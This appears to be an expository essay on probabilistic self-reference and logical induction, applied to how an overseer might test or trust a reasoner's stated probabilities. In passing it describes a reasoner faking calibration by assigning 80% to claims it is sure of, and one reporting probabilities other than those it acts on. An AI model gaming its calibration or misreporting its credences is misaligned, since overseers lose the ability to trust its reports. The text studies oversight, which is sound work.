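Two of the three derivability conditions carry over easily. If the system proves A, it can prove that A's probability is as close to 1 as one likes. It can also prove that if A → B and A each have a small chance of being false, B's chance of being false is at most the sum of the two. The third condition, □A → □□A, has to change. A reasoner that is at least 90% sure of A may be certain only that it is at least 89.9% sure, and this gap can be as small as one likes but not zero.

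That margin stops the proof. Let L be equivalent to "if L has a probability of at least 90%, then φ". Löb's argument now shows only that φ follows if L has a probability of at least, say, 90.1%. This is slightly weaker than L, so the system cannot conclude L, which the rest of the proof requires.

Armstrong also showed that the analogue is false. The system can prove that 0 = 1 has a probability below 90%, so it can also prove "if 0 = 1 has a probability of at least 90%, then 0 = 1". If the analogue held, the system would then have to prove 0 = 1. This problem doesn't arise for provability in PA, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents PA from proving that 0 = 1 is unprovable.

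This removes a barrier to self-trust, but it doesn't make the system trust itself. The system accepts the conditional about 0 = 1 only because it knows that it does not believe 0 = 1. A reasoner that was certain of the corresponding conditional for every sentence would be overconfident. For example, a reasoner that satisfies the scheme gives a probability of 95% to the sentence "you give this sentence a probability below 95%", and is certain that it gives it more than 90%. It therefore gives only 95% to the conditional "if I am at least 90% sure of this sentence, it is true".

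### What the scheme leaves open

Many different functions satisfy the scheme. *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic* considers truth-teller sentences, such as "you give this sentence a probability above 0.9". If the probability is above 0.9, the reasoner is certain that the sentence is true, so the probability must be 1. If it is below 0.9, the reasoner is certain that the sentence is false, so the probability must be 0. Exactly 0.9 is also possible, for the same reason that 0.3 is possible for W. For each of these three values, the fixed-point proof works using only lists that give the sentence that value, so the scheme does not determine which value the sentence gets.

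The post describes an earlier hope that a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would settle the matter, since in ordinary logic a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is provable" is always provable. Truth-tellers can arise in practice. Suppose an overseer will approve a run if and only if the reasoner is more than 90% confident that the overseer will approve it. The reasoner could then be certain of approval or certain of refusal, and would be right either way.

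The scheme also does little to constrain conditional judgements. In an example from the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, an agent chooses between a sure payoff of 5 and a gamble that pays 10 unless a certain sentence is true. That sentence is equivalent to "this sentence has a probability below 10%", so its probability is 10% and the gamble is worth 9. Yet an agent that satisfies the scheme can be certain that it will take the 5, while also believing that if it did gamble, the sentence would probably be true. It then values the gamble at less than 5 and takes the sure payoff, so it never tests the belief.

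One reply was that a stronger requirement is hard to formulate. To evaluate the gamble, the agent has to imagine a world in which it gambles. If it also had to know itself accurately in that world, it would see that gambling was not the better choice, which conflicts with the assumption that it gambles. But the objection remains serious for anyone who wants to use the scheme to choose actions, because most decisions depend on what would happen if one chose differently.

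For an overseer, the scheme's most important limitation is that it concerns the reasoner's knowledge of its own probabilities, which can be wrong. The existence proof works for any consistent theory, including PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". A reasoner built on that theory would be certain of a falsehood and would know its own degree of certainty to within any margin of error.

### Leaving some sentences without a single probability

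Paradoxes of this kind also affect rules for deferring to someone else. Schechter's *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles* starts from a very weak rule that one should give no credence to "A is true, and the rational credence in A is 0". Let L be equivalent to "the rational credence in L is 0". Then L is also equivalent to "L is true, and the rational credence in L is 0", so by the rule the rational credence in L is 0. This proves L, but a proved claim should not have a credence of 0.

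Total Trust implies Schechter's rule, because learning that the expert's credence is at most 0 should lower one's own to 0. The paradox does not arise in the theorems of Dorst and colleagues, where claims are sets of possibilities, because no set in their models corresponds to L. Schechter lists several responses to the paradox, each with a drawback. One could abandon the rule, accept a contradiction, arrange credences in a hierarchy of levels, or hold that L has no rational credence even though it seems meaningful.

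Banning such sentences is difficult because a speaker may not know that a statement refers to itself. In an example of Campbell-Moore's, a candidate called Smith claims not to have high credence in anything the future Prime Minister says that day. Smith is the future Prime Minister but does not know it, and so does not realize that the claim refers to itself.

Campbell-Moore therefore keeps the sentences and lets some of them have a range of probabilities. The method extends Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth, which settles sentences in stages. Campbell-Moore's version starts with a set of possible worlds, each weighted by how likely it is. The facts in each world first settle the sentences that do not mention truth or probability. Claims about the probabilities of those sentences come next, then claims about those claims, and so on. Once a sentence is settled, its value does not change at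 later stages.

Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, and ψ is true in the first, false in the second and unsettled in the third. The probability of ψ then ranges from 1/3, counting only the first world, to 2/3, counting the third as well. So "ψ has a probability of at least 0.3" is true, "at least 0.7" is false, and "at least 0.5" stays unsettled. If the process starts with nothing settled, the 30% sentence is never settled in any world, because settling it would require already knowing how likely it is. Its range is therefore 0 to 1, whereas Christiano's scheme gives it exactly 0.3.

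On this approach, a reasoner can have a form of exact self-knowledge. If it is true, in Kripke's staged sense, that φ has a probability of at least a, the reasoner is certain that it does. This requirement does not apply to claims that never get settled, so W causes no contradiction. The approach can also satisfy a version of the Gaifman condition. It has the drawback that Schechter describes, because some sentences get no single probability that an overseer could compare with a threshold.

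### What an overseer could test

No program satisfies Christiano's scheme in full, but an overseer can easily test individual instances of it. The overseer can ask for the probability that the file survives, and then for the probability that the first answer was between 0.98 and 1. Since the overseer already has the first answer, it can check the second without understanding the program. If the answers are 0.99 and then 0.5, the reasoner is uncertain about its own credence.

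Repeating the first question shows what margin makes sense. If the answers vary between 0.97 and 0.995, the reasoner's probability is too unstable for it to know more precisely than that, and the run will sometimes pass a threshold of 0.99 and sometimes fail it.

Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. A reasoner that is unsure of its own credences is modest in the formal sense, so the overseer cannot consistently follow Reflection towards it. A designer could easily make a system pass by having it work out its answer to the first question before replying to the second, and it would then pass even if it had made up the 99%. A good answer to the 30% sentence is no better evidence, since a system trained on text that discusses the sentence could simply repeat the number. The tests also check only the probabilities the reasoner reports, and it might act on different ones.

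The overseer also cannot settle the matter by asking the reasoner whether its knowledge of its own probabilities is always accurate to within any margin, however small. If this were true of a reasoner, and the reasoner knew that it gave equivalent sentences equal probabilities, it would have to give the claim a probability of 0.

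## How a logical inductor comes to trust its later beliefs

Unlike Christiano's function, a logical inductor can run as an ordinary program. Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced this kind of reasoner in 2016 and proved that it also comes to trust its later beliefs. For example, it comes to expect that if its later self gives claims a probability above 90%, at least 90% of them will be true.

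*Logical Induction* lists 17 properties that a good reasoner about mathematics might have. Its algorithm was designed to have only two of them: a program can run it, and nobody with limited computing power can make unlimited money by betting against it. Ten more, including self-trust, follow from these two.

### A market in sentences

A logical inductor gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1 on each day, where a "day" is one round of computation. The price of φ on day n, written P<sub>n</sub>(φ), is the inductor's credence in φ. At that price, anyone can buy or sell a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false.

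The inductor learns from a slow theorem prover that adds sentences to a list. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The inductor's task is to assign good probabilities to sentences long before the prover reaches them.

The traders are programs that see the prices and place orders. An efficient trader must work out its instructions for day n within a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n<sup>3</sup>. *Logical Induction* gives an example of a trader who knows some arithmetic and meets these prices:

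| Sentence | Price | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 90 cents | Buy 4 shares |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 5 cents | Sell 3 shares |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | Sell 1 share |

The order costs $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. Its value depends on which sentences are true, which the prover may not have settled yet. The definition therefore covers every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the current list and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each labelling gives the trader's cash and shares a plausible value. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

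Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 10, the trader can be down by at most $4.50 before then. From day 10 on, every share is certainly worth $1, so the trader gains another 50 cents each day and exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that PA neither proves nor disproves. If PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone, a trader might buy ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, every allowed labelling makes at least one of the two true, so the shares are together worth at least $10.

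A logical inductor is a market that satisfies the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficient trader can exploit the market by winning an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount. This is much weaker than being safe from every Dutch book, since a trader may still win a million dollars.

The criterion forces the inductor to learn patterns. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input but takes longer and longer to run. For each n, running the program proves the claim "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2", but the proof may appear on the list long after day n. If the inductor's day-n price for the nth claim kept dropping below 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and make at least 5 cents. The day-n price must therefore approach $1 as n grows, however late the proofs arrive.

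The inductor's own future prices are also outputs of a program, so PA can prove what each one will be, though the computation may be enormous. The inductor can therefore learn patterns in these prices in the same way.

### Setting prices against every trader

Traders' orders depend on the day's prices, and the algorithm needs to know the orders to set those prices. This could be impossible if orders changed abruptly with prices. For example, a trader could buy the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" when its price is below 50 cents and sell it otherwise. This trader would profit at any price. The framework therefore requires orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader who buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

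The algorithm has three parts:

1. The market maker takes a single trader's instructions for the day and looks for suitable prices. It uses a map that adds the number of shares ordered to the price, keeping the result between 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some prices stay the same under this map. At those prices, the trader buys only what costs $1 and sells only what costs nothing, so it cannot profit. If the trader orders 10 × (0.7 − price) shares, for example, the price that stays the same is 0.7. The market maker searches for fractions close enough to such prices that the trader gains at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars on day n, which adds up to less than $1 over all days.
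2. The budgeter scales down a trader's orders so that its plausible losses never exceed a budget of b dollars.
3. The trading firm combines all efficient traders into one. It brings in the kth trader on day k, runs it with every whole-dollar budget b, and gives each version a weight of 2<sup>−k−b</sup>. The weighted losses add up to at most $2. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, its share of the firm's profits would have no upper limit, and the firm would exploit the market too.

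Each day, the market maker sets prices against the trading firm. Since the firm cannot exploit these prices, no efficient trader can.

Such an algorithm is far too slow to use. The market maker tries one list of prices after another and checks each against every way of labelling the sentences in the firm's orders true or false. For 100 sentences, there are about 10<sup>30</sup> ways to do this. *Logical Induction* describes the algorithm as having an "abysmal runtime". The algorithm also cannot focus on a question that someone needs answered.

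### Buying today and selling later

The price of each sentence φ converges to a limit, P<sub>∞</sub>(φ), because otherwise a trader could make unlimited profits at bounded risk. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, for example, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 40 and sell it at 60, gaining 20 cents each time. The trader must limit its holdings, because if it bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000, its possible losses would have no limit. Holding at most one share at a time keeps its risk below a dollar.

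A similar trade connects today's price with what the inductor expects the price to be later. The inductor prices only sentences, so Garrabrant and colleagues build its estimate of a quantity X between 0 and 1 from the prices of sentences about X. With a precision of ten, the estimate is the average price of "X > 0", "X > 0.1" and so on up to "X > 0.9". If the inductor is certain that X is 0.62, seven of these sentences have a price of 1 and the estimate is 0.7. The precision increases by one each day. E<sub>n</sub>(X) is the estimate on day n.

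Suppose that the price of φ<sub>n</sub> on day n is 0.60, but the inductor's estimate of the price on some later day f(n) is 0.70. A trader can buy a share for 60 cents and sell, for 70 cents, a promise to pay whatever the later price turns out to be. The promise is a bundle of shares in sentences about that price. On day f(n), the trader sells the share at the new price, q, and owes q on the promise. The trader makes about 10 cents whatever q is. If the estimate is below today's price, the reverse trade works. The trader has to wait for the prover to confirm q before its accounts are settled, but it can limit how many promises are outstanding. If gaps of this size kept appearing, the trader would exploit the market. The gap must therefore shrink to zero:

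P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) ≈ E<sub>n</sub>(P<sub>f(n)</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>)).

*Logical Induction* calls this theorem "no expected net update". The theorem resembles van Fraassen's argument about the forecaster whose 50% was bound to fall below 20% overnight, but a logical inductor may make this mistake any finite number of times.

The published proof is less direct. On day f(n), the inductor's estimate of its own price for φ<sub>n</sub> is almost exactly right. By the preemptive learning theorem, if prices for such a sequence will later fit a pattern, they already fit it on day n. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying sentences before their prices rose.

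The later day, f(n), must be given by a deferral function, which means that f(n) is always greater than n and that a program can compute it in time polynomial in f(n). The functions n + 1, 2n and 2<sup>n</sup> all qualify, so the later self may have thought for exponentially longer. The limit on computing time lets the trader recognize the day for selling when it arrives. If f(n) were n + 1 or n + 2 depending on a very distant digit of π, both days could pass before the trader could tell which was meant.

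### The self-trust theorem

A match between today's price and the average later price is not yet trust in the later prices. An inductor could expect an average of 0.47 while thinking that its high later prices would be mistakes. The self-trust theorem rules this out in the long run:

E<sub>n</sub>(1(φ<sub>n</sub>) · w<sub>n</sub>) ≳ p<sub>n</sub> · E<sub>n</sub>(w<sub>n</sub>).

The terms have the following meanings:

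- **φ<sub>n</sub>** is the nth in a sequence of sentences that an efficient program can write down, such as "program number n finishes its run without deleting the file". Writing the sentence must be easy, but finding out whether it is true can be hard.
- **1(φ<sub>n</sub>)** is 1 if φ<sub>n</sub> is true and 0 if it is false.
- **p<sub>n</sub>** is a threshold, such as 0.9. It may vary from day to day, and may even depend continuously on the inductor's prices.
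- **w<sub>n</sub>** is a soft version of "my price for φ<sub>n</sub> on day f(n) is above p<sub>n</sub>". It is 0 if the later price is at or below the threshold, and 1 if the price exceeds it by at least a small margin δ<sub>n</sub>. In between, it rises in a straight line. With a threshold of 0.9 and a margin of 0.01, a later price of 0.905 gets a weight of one half.
- **≳** means that any shortfall of the left side shrinks to zero. For every error one cares to name, the left side is at least the right side minus that error from some day on.

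Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the inductor's expected weight today on the claim's later price exceeding 0.9 is 0.2. Its expected weight today on the later price exceeding 0.9 and the claim being true must then be at least about 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Dividing by 0.2 gives the more familiar conditional form, in which the inductor now considers the claim at least about 90% likely given that its later price will exceed 0.9, even if the current price is much lower.

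For example, suppose the inductor gives a probability of 0.2 to a claim's later price being 0.95, 0.5 to it being 0.5, and 0.3 to it being 0.1. The expected later price is 0.19 + 0.25 + 0.03 = 0.47, so today's price should be about 0.47. The probability that the claim is true and its later price is above 0.9 should be about 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, which is more than the required 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

These figures use a stronger theorem, from which self-trust follows in two steps:

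1. In an estimate weighted by w<sub>n</sub>, the inductor can replace the truth of φ<sub>n</sub> with its later price: E<sub>n</sub>(1(φ<sub>n</sub>) · w<sub>n</sub>) ≈ E<sub>n</sub>(P<sub>f(n)</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) · w<sub>n</sub>). This is the no-expected-net-update theorem again, restricted to some of the possible later prices.
2. Whenever w<sub>n</sub> is above 0, the later price is above p<sub>n</sub>. The right side is therefore at least about p<sub>n</sub> · E<sub>n</sub>(w<sub>n</sub>).

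The result resembles Total Trust, with the later self as the expert. The first step also gives something closer to Reflection. If the weight selects later prices between 0.89 and 0.91, with a gradual cutoff at each end, the inductor's credence given such a price must be between about 0.89 and 0.91. Reflection was contradictory for experts who are unsure of their own credences, but the later self's uncertainty about its own prices shrinks to zero.

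The theorem's error is an absolute amount, so the guarantee is weak for rare cases. Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and the expected weight on the later probability exceeding it is 0.001. The theorem then requires a weight of at least 0.00099, minus the error, on the later probability exceeding the threshold and the claim being true. If the error is still 0.001, the inductor could put zero weight on the claim being true in these cases without violating the bound. Dividing the bound by the expected weight is safe only if that weight does not shrink towards zero.

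### Why the threshold has to be soft

The theorem would be false with a sharp threshold. Let φ<sub>n</sub> be the sentence "my price for this sentence on day f(n) is below 0.5". If the price on day f(n) is 0.5 or more, φ<sub>n</sub> is false by definition. The inductor learns this, so it gives almost no weight to "my later price for φ<sub>n</sub> is at least 0.5 and φ<sub>n</sub> is true".

The later price itself approaches 0.5, much as the 30% sentence gets a probability of 0.3 under Christiano's scheme. It ends up so close to 0.5 that efficient traders cannot tell in advance which side it will fall on. Today's price is therefore about 0.5 too, which means that the inductor gives a probability of about one half to a later price below 0.5 and one half to a later price of 0.5 or more. The results for three versions of the threshold are:

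| Condition on the later price | Expected weight on the condition | Expected weight on the condition and the sentence | Minimum that self-trust requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5, sharp | About 0.5 | About 0 | About 0.25 |
| Above 0.5, soft | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Above 0.49, soft | About 1 | About 0.5 | About 0.49 |

The soft threshold at 0.5 works because a price barely above 0.5 gets almost no weight. With a margin of 0.01, a price of 0.500001 has a weight of 0.0001. The margin may shrink from day to day, as long as an efficient program can compute it. The later price must then approach 0.5 faster than the margin shrinks.

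The inductor is right not to trust its later self at the sharp threshold, because a later price of exactly 0.5 would make the sentence false, whatever the later self had concluded. The soft version lets the inductor take this into account while still trusting its later prices in general. The exact form of the threshold should rarely matter for claims that do not depend on the price, such as whether a program deletes a file.

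A rule with a sharp cutoff can create this kind of dependence. Suppose an overseer will cancel a run if the inductor's later price for "the run will go ahead" is at least 0.5, and will let it go ahead otherwise. The sentence is then true exactly when its later price is below 0.5, so the overseer should not take a price just above 0.5 as a sign that the run will probably go ahead.

### No deadline for good behaviour

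All of these guarantees concern the limit as the number of days grows without bound. *Logical Induction* proves that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. Every price, including that of 1 + 1 = 2, could be 0 for the first million days and the criterion would still hold, because each trader's profit in that time, however large, would be finite.

The theorems also apply to sequences of questions. For any sequence and any margin of error, self-trust holds to within that margin after some day, but that day can differ between sequences. Someone who asks one question on one day cannot tell from the theorems whether it is late enough for self-trust to hold to within a given margin. The inductor's answer and its prediction of what it will think tomorrow may each be badly wrong.

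No general formula can supply the missing deadline. The first step in seeing why is that the price of a sentence PA cannot refute does not fall to 0. If it did, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on, spending at most $1 in total. In a labelling that makes the sentence true, the total value of the shares would grow without limit. The same argument with selling shows that the price of a sentence PA cannot prove does not rise to 1.

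Now suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price must be within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. One could then find out whether any sentence is a theorem:

1. Search for a proof, and stop if one turns up.
2. At the same time, watch the price and compare it with the computed deadlines for smaller and smaller margins.
3. If the sentence is not a theorem, its price settles below 1. It will therefore miss one of the deadlines, which shows that no proof exists.

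No program can decide what PA proves, so no program can compute such deadlines. This applies to every logical inductor, even one much faster than the published algorithm. People could still measure how well a particular inductor does on particular kinds of question, but they could not use the criterion to predict the results.

### Losing trust at the limit

The self-trust theorem covers every deferral function, however fast it grows, but not the prices the inductor finally settles on. *Logical Inductors that trust their limits* (Garrabrant, 2016) gives an example in which trust in these prices fails.

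The example modifies the published algorithm so that it sets all prices to 0 forever if the prover ever finds a contradiction in PA. Since PA is consistent, this never happens, and the prices are the same as before. But PA can now prove that every price has a limit, because the usual proof applies if PA is consistent, and the limit is 0 if it is not.

Let ⊤ be a tautology, such as "either it is raining or it is not". The inductor's price for ⊤ approaches 1, but its estimate of the limit of that price does not. The inductor learns that the limit is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, so its estimate approaches its credence that PA is consistent. PA can neither prove nor refute its own consistency, so that credence settles strictly between 0 and 1. If it settles at 0.7, the inductor prices ⊤ at nearly $1 while expecting a final price of only 0.7 × $1 + 0.3 × $0 = $0.70.

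A trader cannot profit from this gap of 30 cents. The trader could sell the tautology and buy a claim to its limiting price, but that claim pays out only when the prover settles what the limit is. To do that, the prover would have to settle whether PA is consistent, which it never does. The gap exists only for the limiting price. For any computable later day, the inductor learns to expect that the prover will not have found a contradiction by then, so it expects the tautology's price on that day to be close to 1.

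Garrabrant asked whether some other logical inductor over PA trusts its own limiting prices. One reader proposed an inductor that would switch to a consistent set of sentences if PA turned out to be inconsistent. The reader then found a false step in the proof, which suggested that the construction does not work.

The limiting prices assign 1 to every theorem of PA and 0 to everything PA refutes, and they obey the laws of probability on all other sentences. Yet a market that used them from the first day would fail the logical induction criterion.

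A trader could exploit it by buying, on each day n, n shares of the sentence "0 = S(S(…S(0)…))" with n copies of S, meaning that zero equals n. PA refutes this sentence, so its limiting price is 0 and the shares cost nothing. But the sentence is more than n characters long, so it does not appear in any theorem on the list for day n. Some allowed labelling therefore makes it true, which makes the trader's shares worth at least n dollars in that labelling. The trader risks nothing, and the plausible value of its holdings has no upper limit.

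The trader never collects any money, because the prover eventually refutes every one of these sentences, but the definition counts the shares as possibly valuable until then. A real logical inductor has to charge a small price for such sentences until the prover refutes them, even when it is nearly certain that they are false. The criterion is therefore a standard for reasoners that are still learning from a particular prover, not a measure of accuracy. The limiting prices fail it even though they are right about everything PA can settle, and an inductor that prices every truth at 0 for its first million days can pass.

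## Applying the self-trust theorems to a different reasoner

A logical inductor comes to trust its own later prices, but an overseer has to decide whether to trust another reasoner's. The self-trust theorem would help if the reasoner were related to the overseer as the inductor's later self is to its earlier self. To see how far this holds, suppose the overseer is a logical inductor over PA. No real overseer is a logical inductor, but a real overseer can hardly expect stronger guarantees than this one gets.

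### What the proof uses

The proof in *Logical Induction* relies on the fact that the later self's price for a claim is also its credence in that claim. If the later price is 0.95, the later self considers the claim 95% likely, and the proof uses the preemptive learning theorem to draw a conclusion about today's credence.

When the reasoner is not the overseer, the probability it states can differ from the overseer's later credence. Suppose the reasoner will state 0.95, and the overseer's own credence after hearing this will be 0.6. Self-trust then sets the overseer's credence today at about 0.6, without using the 0.95.

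The later self runs a known program, learns from the same list of theorems and satisfies the same criterion. Another reasoner might share some of these features. For example, the overseer may well have the reasoner's program, and can then learn patterns in its answers, as it can for any program. This helps the overseer predict that the reasoner will give a claim a probability of 0.95, but not whether the claim is true. Without the program, the overseer has to receive the answers as observations. *Logical Induction* suggests that an inductor could also assign probabilities to sentences about observed facts, such as the pixels of a webcam image, but leaves the details to later work.

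A bigger difference is the source of each reasoner's list of theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the list as the output of a theorem prover for a trusted theory. The later self has seen everything on the earlier self's list, plus more from the same source. But a different reasoner that works in ZFC uses a source that the overseer has not accepted. One that works in PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" learns falsehoods from its source.

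The overseer should not trust another reasoner just because it satisfies the same criterion. *Logical Induction* proves that conditioning all of an inductor's prices on an extra axiom produces a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. The overseer could therefore condition its own prices on "PA is inconsistent" and obtain a second inductor, which would also come to trust its own later prices. Suppose a program deletes the file only if it finds a PA proof of 0 = 1. The second inductor would become almost certain that the program will delete the file. The overseer should not follow this inductor, even though all of the inductor's prices are the overseer's own conditional prices.

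Even two inductors over PA can disagree. In the limit, they assign the same probabilities to all sentences that PA proves or refutes, but on any given day one may be much further from those limiting values than the other. They can also disagree forever about sentences that PA leaves open.

To trust the reasoner's 0.95, the overseer needs grounds to expect that its own credence will be close to 0.95 once it hears the reasoner's answer. It could learn to follow the reasoner from the reasoner's record. If it has done so by the time it hears the answer, its credence will be close to 0.95, and by the self-trust theorem it already trusts its own later credence.

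### Betting on the reasoner's record

*Logical Induction* compares an inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked formulas that Srinivasa Ramanujan often produced without proof. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could trust new ones that he was far from being able to prove. Formally, an efficient program lists theorems without their proofs, and the inductor learns to believe each theorem by about the time it is listed. This result requires every claim on the list to be a theorem, so it doesn't cover a reasoner whose claims are sometimes false when it is 99% confident in them.

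A theorem called recurring unbiasedness allows for such failures. It concerns a list of claims φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub> and so on, each of which PA can prove or refute, and which an efficient program can write down. Each claim gets a weight w<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. They determine which claims count, and they may depend continuously on the inductor's prices. The inductor's bias over the first n claims is

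Σ<sub>i≤n</sub> w<sub>i</sub>(P<sub>i</sub>(φ<sub>i</sub>) − t<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>i≤n</sub> w<sub>i</sub>,

where t<sub>i</sub> is 1 if PA proves claim i and 0 if PA refutes it. According to the theorem, the bias comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again, and if it converges, it converges to zero.

*Logical Induction* proves this for an inductor's own prices and does not discuss a second reasoner, but one can infer a result about a second reasoner by choosing weights that depend on its stated probabilities. For example, the weight can be 1 when the reasoner states a probability of about 99% and fall gradually to 0 as the stated probability moves away from 99%. The bias then compares the overseer's credences with the truth only on the reasoner's 99% claims.

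Suppose that 90% of these claims are true. If the overseer copied the reasoner and priced them at 99 cents, a trader could sell a share in each and pay out a dollar nine times in ten, gaining 9 cents per share on average. If the overseer ignored the reasoner and priced them at 60 cents, a trader could buy the shares and gain 30 cents on each, on average. An inductor cannot lose money in this way forever, so its average credence in these claims must keep returning to about 90%. If no efficient method can tell which claims are more likely than others, another theorem in *Logical Induction* implies that the overseer's credence in each new claim approaches 90%.

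The bets still work if the reasoner's program is secret, its axioms are false and its motives are bad. Even a reasoner whose 99% claims were nearly always false would be useful, because the overseer would learn to assign those claims probabilities near zero. The overseer only needs to see each stated probability in time and get the answers later. If a slow reasoner takes months over one claim, the list can contain filler such as "1 + 1 = 2" until the claim is ready.

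*Logical Induction* points out that a reasoner can make its 80% claims look well calibrated by assigning 80% to some claims it is sure of, which makes up for failures among the others. An overseer can detect this cheating by giving weight only to the harder claims, provided that some efficient program can identify them.

But if the reasoner is an efficient program, the idealized overseer is not really weaker in the long run. Its market includes every such program as a trader, so it will eventually learn whatever the reasoner's answers could have taught it, without hearing any of them. *Logical Induction* notes that the market can also be built from a narrower class of traders, such as programs whose running time grows only in proportion to the day number, although it then has fewer good properties. This narrower market is closer to a real overseer. Its traders could still make the bets in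 the example if they could see the reasoner's answers, because comparing a stated probability with a price takes very little computation.

A good record also does not guarantee that any particular decision is right. Suppose the reasoner is reliable on every claim except the one about the file the company must not lose. A trader who buys one share in each claim loses at most a dollar on that one, and the long-run averages do not change. The overseer could therefore lose the file even though all the theorems hold.

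### Mistakes that come in clusters

Recurring unbiasedness does not guarantee that the bias converges. *Logical Induction* shows why with a sequence of sentences grouped into clusters, each ten times as large as the one before. All the sentences in a cluster are true if a certain digit of π is even, and false if it is odd. The Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, gives the position of the digit:

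| Sentences | Size of cluster | Position of the digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 to 11 | 10 | 7 |
| 12 to 111 | 100 | 61 |
| 112 to 1,111 | 1,000 | A number too long to write out |

A reasoner that cannot predict the later digits should give each of these sentences 50%. When a cluster ends, it makes up about 90% of all the sentences so far. At least about 90% of the sentences so far are then true if the cluster is true, and at most about 10% if it is false. At that point 50% looks badly wrong even though it is correct. It looks right only while the share of true sentences is passing 50%.

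An overseer comparing reasoners by their records could easily choose the wrong one. Just after a large cluster of true sentences, a reasoner that gave every sentence a probability of 99% has a Brier score below 0.1, while one that gave every sentence 50% has a score of 0.25. Lower scores are better, so the overconfident reasoner looks better. If the next cluster is false, the overconfident reasoner's score rises to about 0.88.

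Clusters in the claims do no harm if the reasoner knows the answers. A reasoner that could compute the digits would correctly assign each sentence a probability of 1 or 0, and the overseer would learn to follow it. The danger is that the reasoner's mistakes are clustered. For example, it might be 99% sure that each of thousands of programs is safe because it is 99% sure that a software library they all use is safe. Thousands of successful runs would then be evidence about only one uncertain judgement, the one about the library.

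Another theorem, unbiasedness from feedback, guarantees that the bias converges to zero even for the clusters, but only on claims that are far enough apart. The overseer counts only the claims from certain days f(1), f(2), f(3), .... These days must be spaced so that a program can decide each counted claim in time proportional to the number of the next counted day. The function f must also be a deferral function, as in the self-trust theorem.

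This leaves almost nothing to count for the clusters. Sentence 12 depends on the 61st digit of π, which is easy to compute. Sentence 112 depends on a digit so distant that the number of the next counted day would also be too long to write out. *Logical Induction* accepts that the inductor's prices for the sentences in between may be pure guesswork. An overseer who can choose the test questions can avoid this by choosing ones that can be answered quickly, but the guarantee then covers only such questions.

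### Trusting a stronger theory not to contradict itself

When the reasoner supplies proofs in a stronger theory, the overseer can learn something about the theory itself. *Logical Induction* proves that an inductor over PA comes to believe that any consistent theory is free of contradictions up to any computable length, provided that a program can list the theory's axioms. For any computable function f, the price on day n of the sentence

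"no proof of a contradiction in this theory has f(n) or fewer symbols"

approaches 1. The function can grow as fast as the Ackermann function. PA can prove each of these sentences by checking every string of symbols up to the given length. The sentences are also easy to write down, so the inductor learns the pattern long before anyone could finish the checks.

If ZFC is consistent, the overseer therefore comes to expect no proof of a contradiction from it within a billion symbols, or within any length a program can compute. But its credence in the general statement "ZFC is consistent" stays below 1, because PA cannot prove it.

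*Logical Induction* describes this result as unimpressive by itself, since any algorithm that assumed consistency until it saw a contradiction would achieve the same. But such an algorithm would trust an inconsistent theory until it found the contradiction. A logical inductor, by contrast, learns to distrust each inconsistent theory listed by an efficient program promptly, even if the theory's shortest contradiction is extremely long.

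None of this amounts to believing that what a theory proves is true, because the theorem also applies to PA plus "PA is inconsistent", which is consistent even though that added axiom is false.

Consistency is still enough for trusting claims that something never happens, and ruling out contradictions up to a certain length gives a guarantee for a limited number of steps. Suppose the reasoner has a million-symbol proof that a program never deletes the file, and each step of the program's run takes a thousand symbols to write out in a proof. If the program deleted the file at step five million, combining the record of its run with the reasoner's proof would give a proof of a contradiction about five billion symbols long. An overseer who is confident that the theory has no such proof of that length or shorter can be equally confident that the file will survive the first five million steps.

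An inductor can reach the same conclusion from experience. *Logical Induction* proves that if an efficient program lists programs that never halt, the inductor learns not to expect the nth one to halt within f(n) steps, for any computable function f. Suppose the list consists of programs that ZFC proves will never delete the file, each altered to halt exactly when it deletes the file. If ZFC is consistent, none of them halts. The overseer's credence that the nth program deletes the file within f(n) steps therefore approaches zero, even if PA cannot prove any of the programs safe.

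This is an inference from the theorem, and it is the closest this kind of overseer comes to trusting a stronger prover. It would work equally well for proofs in PA plus "PA is inconsistent". It does not extend to proofs of the claim that a backup will eventually finish, because consistency does not guarantee that such a claim is true.

### Trust as not wanting to change the reasoner

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. The definition is relative to a set of possible modifications. If each version of an agent trusts the next, the properties that those modifications could remove persist, or "tile" in the paper's terms.

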